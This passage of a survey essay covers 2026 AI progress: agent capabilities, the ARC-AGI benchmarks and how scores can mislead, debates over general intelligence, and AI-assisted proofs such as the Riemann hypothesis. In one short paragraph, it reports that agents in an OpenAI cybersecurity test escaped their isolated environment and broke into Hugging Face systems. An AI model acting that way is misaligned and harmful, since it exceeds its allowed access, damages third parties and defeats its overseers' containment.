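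Karpathy had expected programming to come first because code is text and programmers already have software that shows what an agent changed. He contrasted code with presentation slides, which are visual and have no such tool. Patel thought this could not be the whole explanation, because he had struggled to get useful results even from text-only tasks, such as picking clips from a transcript.

By April 2026, Karpathy was giving a fuller explanation. In a post that Willison quoted, he wrote that OpenAI's free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while its best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. He thought the difference arose because computers can automatically check code but not writing, and because businesses pay more for code. If he is right, fast progress in programming is weak evidence about how soon agents will do jobs whose results can't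 be scored automatically.

### How strictly to read "employee"

One could define an intern as someone who spends a day on a written task and hands in work that a colleague has to check. Coding agents met that standard in early 2026, about nine years ahead of Karpathy's forecast. His claim that agents "just don't work" is out of date for software.

Employers usually also want someone they don't have to watch. Most of the faults Karpathy listed early in 2026 were reasons that agents still needed supervision. An agent that never asks what its manager meant, for example, has to be watched however well it writes code. By October, agents were finishing whole projects from one request, but he also warned that people's ability to review and understand the work was falling behind, according to 凤凰网. Reviewing a finished project may be harder than approving each edit.

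凤凰网 also reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Agents capable enough to do this need tighter limits than an intern does.

Karpathy expected companies to replace people gradually. He told Patel to watch call centers, where he thought AI might handle 80% of the calls while each person supervised about five AIs and took the rest. Such a company would save a lot of labor even though none of its agents could do the whole job.

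Memory is the requirement that shows the least progress in his later statements. He wanted an agent that would remember something after being told once, and he imagined a system that would review each day's events and store them in a small set of weights for each user. The agents he now relies on have got much better at long tasks, but he has not described one that learns a job this way. If "employee" means someone who knows the work better after a year than on the first day, that part of his forecast is unresolved.

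## Do rising benchmark scores show general intelligence?

Karpathy judges agents by asking whether he would hire them. AI companies more often point to benchmark scores, but Chollet has argued since *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score need not reflect intelligence. One of his examples in that paper is chess. In the 1970s, many researchers assumed that a program would need planning, learning and other general abilities to beat the best human players, because people use those abilities to play chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of them. Its builders had learned how to make a program that could only play chess.

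Chollet therefore separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A simplified version of his definition is

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge that designers or evolution built in, and experience is the data or practice the system has had. Difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has encountered before. If two students reach the same grade, the one who needed less teaching is more intelligent by this measure. The full definition relies on the lengths of the shortest computer programs, which no method can calculate in general, so researchers need a test that approximates it.

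The formula also explains how developers can increase a program's skill by adding data. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has seen with the right response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples, it could master any video game that a computer can simulate. More data would raise its score indefinitely, but its ability to handle anything unlike its examples would stay the same. In 2019 he thought neural networks were much like this program.

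### A new rule for every puzzle

Chollet published a test called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an example that Willison reproduced, the grids contain some rectangles and a few single blue squares. The solver must draw a line between the blue squares and change every rectangle that the line crosses to blue.

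Most people see the rule quickly, but each puzzle has a different rule, so solving one doesn't help much with the next. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Chollet designed them this way to make memorization useless.

For five years the test was very hard for language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet had started a foundation, ARC Prize, with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests. In its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, but he did not consider it to be AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

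In 2025, after o3, he also halved his estimate of the time to AGI, from about ten years to about five.

Whether o3 refuted Chollet's earlier claim that language models are an off-ramp on the way to AGI depends on what counts as a language model. He considered o3 a new kind of system because he thought it searched through possible chains of reasoning until it found one that fitted the puzzle, though he admitted he was speculating about how it worked. Models without this reasoning step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). So he was right that making the models of 2023 bigger would not be enough. But o3 still produces its reasoning as text, one token at a time, and developers were able to add the missing step to a language model.

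The later versions of the test tried to stay ahead of such improvements:

- ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder, often combining several steps. An average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the original test.
- ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal.

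### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few buttons and can click on a cell. An AI must find out what the buttons do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The score for a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the AI made and h is the number a typical successful human player made. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score has a ceiling so that one lucky shortcut cannot make up for failures elsewhere.

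When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

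| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec. 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec. 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2025 | NVARC (competition winner) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
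| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | About $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2026 | Fields Model (competition winner) | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | About $475 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | About $340 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Dec. 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 81.2% | – |
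| ARC-AGI-3 | Dec. 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 100% | – |

The December 2026 results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Each ARC-AGI-3 cost is the price of a whole run divided by its 55 games.

People are still cheaper than AI. ARC Prize paid them roughly $5 per puzzle on the first test and about $13 per game on the third, plus $5 for each game they completed. But the cost of AI can fall very fast. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that the price of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about $4,500 to $12 per puzzle in a year. Most of this saving came from needing fewer attempts, as o3 had made 1,024 per puzzle at about $4.50 each.

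GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because each used a different harness, the software that passes each frame of the game to the model and sends back its moves. In the standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move and summarizes the history when it gets too long. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so remembering earlier thoughts seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

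ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But the higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. It also satisfies a rule Chollet set out in July, when OpenAI complained about the standard harness. He allowed general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software written for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

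ARC Prize found that Astra, with the better harness, needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, and it acknowledged that it was wrong. Astra's notes show that it turned each game into a compact set of rules and coordinates, written in its own shorthand, and used them to plan several moves ahead. This is some evidence against LeCun's claim that language models cannot predict the results of their actions, though these games are much simpler than a kitchen and the same move always has the same effect.

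ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It said before Astra's result that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and pointed out afterward that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

The score also departs from Chollet's own definition, because it counts moves in the game as experience but leaves out everything the model learned in training. A person brings decades of experience to the game too, but no one has read trillions of tokens. Astra learns new games efficiently given what it already knows, but the score doesn't measure how efficiently it acquired that knowledge, which is the subject of Sutskever's comparison of models with people.

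### How a score can mislead

The simplest problem is that a model may have been trained on the test's questions or similar ones. ARC's official questions are private, but many similar ones are public. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it sent the puzzles' colored grids as plain numbers and did not name the test. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's color code. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training data, but could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it had raised the score.

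Developers can also train for a test without having its questions. OpenAI said it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a more thorough method. A model invents new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, little in the real test would be new to the model. This method is a modern version of Chollet's lookup program, though a model that can use one puzzle's reasoning on another is doing more than looking up answers.

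ARC-AGI-3 makes such practice less useful, because its private games differ more from the public ones. But practice can still help, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the company trained Astra on thousands of invented games.

People can put their own knowledge of a test into the harness too. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but remained at 0% on another. The improvement on the first game came from human advice that happened to suit it. NVIDIA (2026) reported a much broader gain in August, when its AVO agent software took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. NVIDIA presents AVO as a general-purpose design. But the ARC Prize Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves, and the foundation refuses to list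 scores on those games for that reason.

Companies can choose which results to publish and what to compare them with. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and summarized old moves. The finding was useful, and ARC Prize later adopted a similar setup. But both scores are for the public games, which are easier, and the same model had scored only 7.8% on the official test. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which appears to be an official score on private games. If so, the comparison favored OpenAI's model, which had both better memory and easier games.

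Even an honest score may measure something narrower than the test's name implies. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry, the Tiny Recursive Model, that has only 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score. Another winner, CompressARC, starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It scored 20% with 76,000 parameters. Both learn impressively from little data, but only for one kind of puzzle. Neither can hold a conversation or write a program, so outscoring GPT-4o on this test doesn't show that they have more general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that ARC may measure aptitude for a class of abstract puzzles.

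ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed, so every game is within human reach, but a typical person would not get a perfect score. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored fairly close to an average person in July, and Astra scores far above one.

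Sutskever is puzzled that models pass hard tests and then bring back a bug they have just fixed. These problems help explain why. A test covers a small part of a job and usually leaves out the messier parts, such as working out which of two earlier fixes caused a new bug.

In February 2025, Nadella dismissed declarations of AGI as "benchmark hacking" and proposed judging AI instead by whether the world economy grows 10% a year, which would double its size in about seven years. No company could raise economic growth by training a model on test questions, and growth would reflect the messy parts of work as well as the neat ones. But growth depends as much on how widely people use AI as on what AI can do. In December 2025, ARC Prize expected the technology available then to take another five to ten years to spread, even among businesses.

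### How general are people?

Some of the disagreement is about whether "general intelligence" is a sensible goal. LeCun says human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general because people cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve. In December 2025 Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be the best at everything, but Hassabis argued that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. He gave chess and modern science as examples of what brains that evolved for hunting and gathering can do.

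LeCun answered with a calculation. Suppose the optic nerve has a million fibers and each is either on or off. The number of ways to sort all the possible signals into "yes" and "no" is

2^(2^1,000,000)

A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, could be wired in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways. It could therefore perform only a tiny fraction of the possible sorting tasks.

The calculation is correct, but nearly all of those tasks are random lists of answers with no pattern to learn, and no computer of any realistic size could perform them either. The calculation shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already acknowledged, and has little bearing on whether they are general in his sense.

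Better evidence for LeCun comes from tasks that do have a pattern. *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives the example of finding the shortest route through a set of points, which people do almost perfectly when there are only a few points. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and hopeless in four. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, none of which the human body evolved to do, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. He concludes that AI should aim for the range of tasks that matter to people, since intelligence has no clear meaning unless a range is specified.

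His examples are hard to reconcile with a later argument from his own foundation, ARC Prize. In 2025 and 2026 it wrote that AI reasons well only in subjects it knows well, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. The longest-route problem suggests that people, too, reason much better about familiar kinds of problem, so the difference between people and AI may be one of degree.

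In 2026 LeCun and several coauthors proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at any task they consider important and can also do useful things that people can't. They think such a system should specialize instead of being equally good at everything. This goal is close to Chollet's, because both emphasize learning new tasks. It is in some ways more demanding than AGI as Hassabis defines it, because matching people would not be enough.

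Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, claims that models already beat most people at most problems that can be solved on paper. If general means broad, this is hard to deny, because hardly anyone can handle graduate physics, contract law and Portuguese grammar as well as a leading model does. Chollet's distinction used to provide an easy answer, that the models had practiced these subjects and would fail at something new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, could still describe a system that knew more than an educated adult while remaining near the bottom on ARC's unfamiliar puzzles, but Astra made that answer much weaker three months later.

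Most of the disagreement is now about Wilson's condition, "on paper". It excludes handling objects and learning a job over several months, and Sutton and Karpathy think today's systems can't do the latter. Someone who counts those abilities as part of general intelligence can accept Wilson's claim and still deny that AGI has arrived.

### Each test falls faster

ARC-AGI-1 was about five years old when o3 passed 75% on it. ARC-AGI-2 was at most 21 months old when four competition teams passed 85%, a threshold that no team had come near in 2025. Their programs had to run offline, so they could not use the largest commercial models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. Optimists point out that skeptics keep naming abilities that AI lacks, and that AI keeps acquiring each one faster than the last.

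Astra's passing ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the view that today's methods cannot handle unfamiliar puzzles. It also somewhat supports shorter timelines, because Chollet had said in advance that a rapid rise in scores on the test would mean real progress.

The trend is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. The three tests don't mark equal steps toward AGI, because their designers decided how hard to make each one. A harder third test would have lasted longer. The companies also had more reason to work on the later versions. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting ARC scores for new models. All three tests also use small colored grids and have answers a computer can check, which makes them easier to train models for than most jobs.

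In December 2024, Chollet proposed a different sign of AGI: people can no longer create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Such tasks are still easy to find if physical ones count, such as tidying a kitchen, but it has become much harder to create on-screen puzzles that qualify.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test invention, using tasks that require a new idea instead of known ones. Its designers will have to keep those tasks easy for ordinary people. If most people cannot come up with the ideas either, a low score would show that AI falls short of inventors, a higher standard than Chollet's.

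## Can current AI make discoveries, or only answer questions?

Long before ARC Prize planned to test whether AI can invent anything, Wolf was asking the same question. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he replied to Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would squeeze a century of scientific discoveries into five to ten years. Amodei imagined something like a country of Einsteins in a data center, but Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continued.

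Wolf argued partly from his own life. He had been a straight-A student who could guess what would be on an exam, and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could seldom invent something that wasn't in a book, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks people wrongly imagine Einstein as a scaled-up top student. His example of a breakthrough is Copernicus's proposal that the earth moves around the sun, which went against everything in his "training dataset". Wolf thought language models were mostly filling in gaps between things people already knew. He wrote that benchmarks encouraged this because they consist of hard questions with known answers.

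Wolf's historical evidence is selective. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf's argument about benchmarks doesn't depend on such stories, though. Developers train models to give answers that people or programs already accept, and it is unclear how that would teach a model to reject an accepted answer. Wolf repeated this case that June, telling Fortune (2025) that language models give plausible answers but lack the creativity to ask original questions.

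Wolf also said what would not change his mind. Some people had pointed to "move 37", which astonished professional Go players when the program AlphaGo played it in a 2016 game. Wolf called it a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and said an Einstein would have invented the game. He was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians had, but said that would not change his mind either.

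### Five kinds of discovery

People use the word "discovery" for at least five achievements:

1. Finding a known result that others have overlooked, such as an old paper that answers a supposedly open question.
2. Solving a problem that someone else has posed, using existing methods.
3. Inventing a new method to solve such a problem.
4. Posing a new problem that turns out to be fruitful, as Bernhard Riemann did in 1859 with his conjecture about prime numbers.
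5. Overturning an accepted theory, as Copernicus did.

Wolf doubts that current AI can pose problems or overturn theories. Posing problems overlaps with solving them, because solving a hard problem requires posing many smaller ones along the way.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, incorrectly wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he knew of no solution. GPT-5's search was still useful, because Bloom had missed those solutions.

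AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved on known mathematical results, but it only had to search for solutions to problems that people chose. A person first writes a program that scores possible solutions. A language model then proposes changes to the code that generates them, software runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones go into the next round. When mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, it matched the best known result on 36 and slightly improved on it in 23, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

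In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model went further and disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and noted that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself", as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Wolf's statement 14 months earlier that language models had created no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is no longer true.

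By August, OpenAI's Astra had solved ten more major problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success. Companies publish their successes, so outsiders cannot work out how often such attempts fail.

### Can a fluid reach infinite speed?

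The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's system proved that it can. The median AI researcher in a 2024 survey had not expected AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

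OpenAI's proof involves an outside force that pushes on the fluid. Mathematicians could already make fluids behave oddly by applying awkward forces, but the prize problem requires a smooth force, as Quanta Magazine explains. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI has denied all such allegations. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied more of the method than OpenAI's announcement implied.

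In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to prove that blowup can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that their proof follows one of the paths experts had expected. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. By Tao's description, the problem had already been posed, and people already had the method in mind but had found it too hard to carry out.

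### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence that AI can invent a method. The conjecture concerns networks in which every node must get one of k colors, and each link has a rule that pairs every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. If some coloring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find. A computer can guess one node's color, follow the links to work out the others, and try another color if it meets a contradiction.

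In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that this becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to be broken. For any small number ε, there is a number of colors for which it is NP-hard to tell apart

- networks in which some coloring obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules, and
- networks in which no coloring obeys more than ε of them.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture matters because it implies limits on solving many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s for this problem always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible result, and Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

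OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, along with 371 other results. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read it that night and sent her impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), who quotes them in *The Mathocalypse*. Proofs in this field usually use a code to represent each possible choice as a long string of bits. They also need a test that can tell a proper string from a fake by reading a few bits, some of them altered at random. Researchers already had several such codes, but Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by some "crazy recursive construction".

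Her praise was qualified. She found the paper's citations often irrelevant and its writing so bad that she needed Astra's help to read it. She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. This was also her first impression, formed when hardly anyone had understood the proof. But few people were better placed to recognize a new code. Khot had posed the problem and others had built the theory around it, while OpenAI's model came up with the construction that completed the proof.

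### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Riemann's conjecture is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every number up to a million predicts about 78,630 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis says that the error always stays about this small:

|π(n) − Li(n)| ≤ C × √n × ln n

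Here π(n) is the number of primes up to n, Li(n) is the prediction, and C is a constant.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. On November 20, Alpöge published a proof he found with Claude.

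Alpöge has described who did what. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem. When OpenAI released its results in October, he recognized one argument as a relative of a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which the task is to count the solutions of an equation. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that has every solution as a zero, m times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions N satisfies

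N ≤ d / m

A larger m gives a sharper bound. But repeated zeros come from taking derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge found a simple setting where combining two ideas got around this, and steered Claude toward the corresponding setting for primes. There, an operation called a theta lift can replace one repeat. Claude suggested chaining together about √X of these lifts for primes up to X. Alpöge thought this step would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

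After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. The later parts use mathematics that he says he has not mastered. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the whole effort took about six weeks, from OpenAI's release on October 6 to November 16. Alpöge's employer sells Claude, so he has a reason to praise it. But he claims less credit than he could have, and he is open about how little of the proof he understands.

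The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have done this alone, and that if AGI had arrived, no mathematician would have had to guide the work. Claude's failure in August fits his view, though the comparison isn't clean, because the result that inspired Alpöge did not exist then. Alpöge saw that an argument about one thing might be the key to something else, which looks a lot like the ingredient Wolf said was missing.

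The originality of the rest is hard to judge because nobody has read it all. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would take some 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematics. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all his computer checks succeeded, including one with a second, independently written checking program. He has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, in which 13 statements still have to be taken on trust. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years before they can explain the ideas for themselves.

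Kit Yates suggested in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof might be mathematics' move 37. Wolf could accept the comparison without changing his view, because he considers move 37 an excellent answer to a question someone else asked. But his prediction about elegance has not come true in the most famous case.

### When the experts had guessed wrong

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Claude produced a proof with much less human help. The determinant of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products, some added and some subtracted. The permanent adds all the same products. For a grid of the numbers 1 to 9, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*). Computers can find the determinant of a huge grid quickly, but nobody has a fast method for the permanent. Leslie Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, from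 the late 1970s, is that no fast method exists if the computer may only add and multiply.

Anthropic's proof shows that for an n × n grid, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

e^(c × (ln n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. Any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰, can be written as e^(100 × ln n). Because (ln n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of ln n, no fixed power is enough. OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, about four hours later.

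*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated it into Lean. It also cites a *New Scientist* report in which Tom Gur of Cambridge University said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a more mixed description. Both proofs start with a difficult compression step and end with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson called diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", though most human inventions also include something old.

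Some other results contradict what experts believed. The fastest way to multiply two n × n grids of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and many specialists were extremely confident that ω was 2. On November 24, OpenAI announced a proof that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. OpenAI and Anthropic have also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

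These results come closest to what Wolf wanted, a system that would ask "What if everyone is wrong about this?" A system that only repeated accepted views, trained on papers by people who believed that ω is 2, should have kept looking for a proof that ω is 2. But Copernicus questioned something that was not on anyone's list of open problems. Everyone knew that the value of ω was an open question, so trying the unpopular answer was a less radical step for a system that could try both.

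### LeCun's exception

LeCun now leaves mathematics out of his criticism. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, six days after OpenAI's release, he said that current AI only replays humanity's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

LeCun's exception is consistent with his main argument, which is about the physical world, and with his view that reasoning in mathematics and code is mostly symbol manipulation. Many people would still call it a retreat. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "never-ending shell game" in which skeptics say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, and that they will reconsider when it does the next thing. Whether this complaint applies to LeCun depends on which of his arguments one considers.

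It is a concession on his other argument, that errors pile up in long answers. A single uncorrected error invalidates a proof, so by that argument a 17-million-line proof should have been out of reach. Alpöge and Claude could produce one because Lean rejects faulty steps, which a model can then correct.

The exception also makes "replay" harder to defend. If a language model can invent a new code for the Unique Games Conjecture, then predicting text does not limit it to repeating what it has read. LeCun then needs another reason to think the same model would only replay knowledge in biology. His best reason may be that a computer can use Lean to check a proof but can't check a theory about cells.

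### What a cheap check is worth

Suppose a model's idea for solving a problem works once in a thousand attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 99.3% with 5,000 attempts and 2% with 20. A company can run thousands of attempts at a proof and use a program to pick out the correct one, but a laboratory that needs two weeks for each experiment might manage 20 in a year.

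Experiments are also less decisive. If a laboratory tested 5,000 ideas, of which five were right, and its test wrongly confirmed 5% of the others, it would end up with about 250 false discoveries and at most five real ones. Lean makes this kind of error very rarely, if at all. Marinka Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast between mathematics, where checking takes almost no resources, and biology, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

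The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If so, AI's strengths would depend on whether work can be tested, rather than on whether it consists of symbols, the boundary LeCun draws. That would exclude philosophical arguments, which consist of symbols but have no test, and include much of the design of computer chips, which are physical objects but can largely be simulated in software.

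This would also explain why AI has achieved so much less in posing problems than in solving them. A program can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a question is worth ten years of someone's work. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that in some cases models had already formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with little human help. But nobody will know for some time whether any of those conjectures is fruitful, since Erdős's question about unit distances was 80 years old when it led to new ideas.

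### Discoveries in the laboratory

AI has made some findings outside mathematics. According to Zitnik, several systems that propose hypotheses and plan experiments have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed. She describes the full cycle, in which a system revises its hypothesis after seeing the result, as still often anecdotal. Anthropic has announced that Claude discovered a new enzyme system (report linked from its *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, 2026). Any confirmed finding of this kind is new knowledge about the physical world and counts against LeCun's claim that AI only replays knowledge there, though none so far has overturned a theory.

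Cao Yuan, a former senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks AI is at least 20 to 30 years away from making Nobel-level discoveries independently. In an August 2026 interview, summarized in 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离职创立Discovery Loop，AI for Science赛道爆发* (2026), he argued that AI can search and combine the concepts it already has but cannot form a new one, as people did with the concept of number. He said AI first needs causal reasoning, long-term memory and continual learning, and he named physical testing as the biggest bottleneck.

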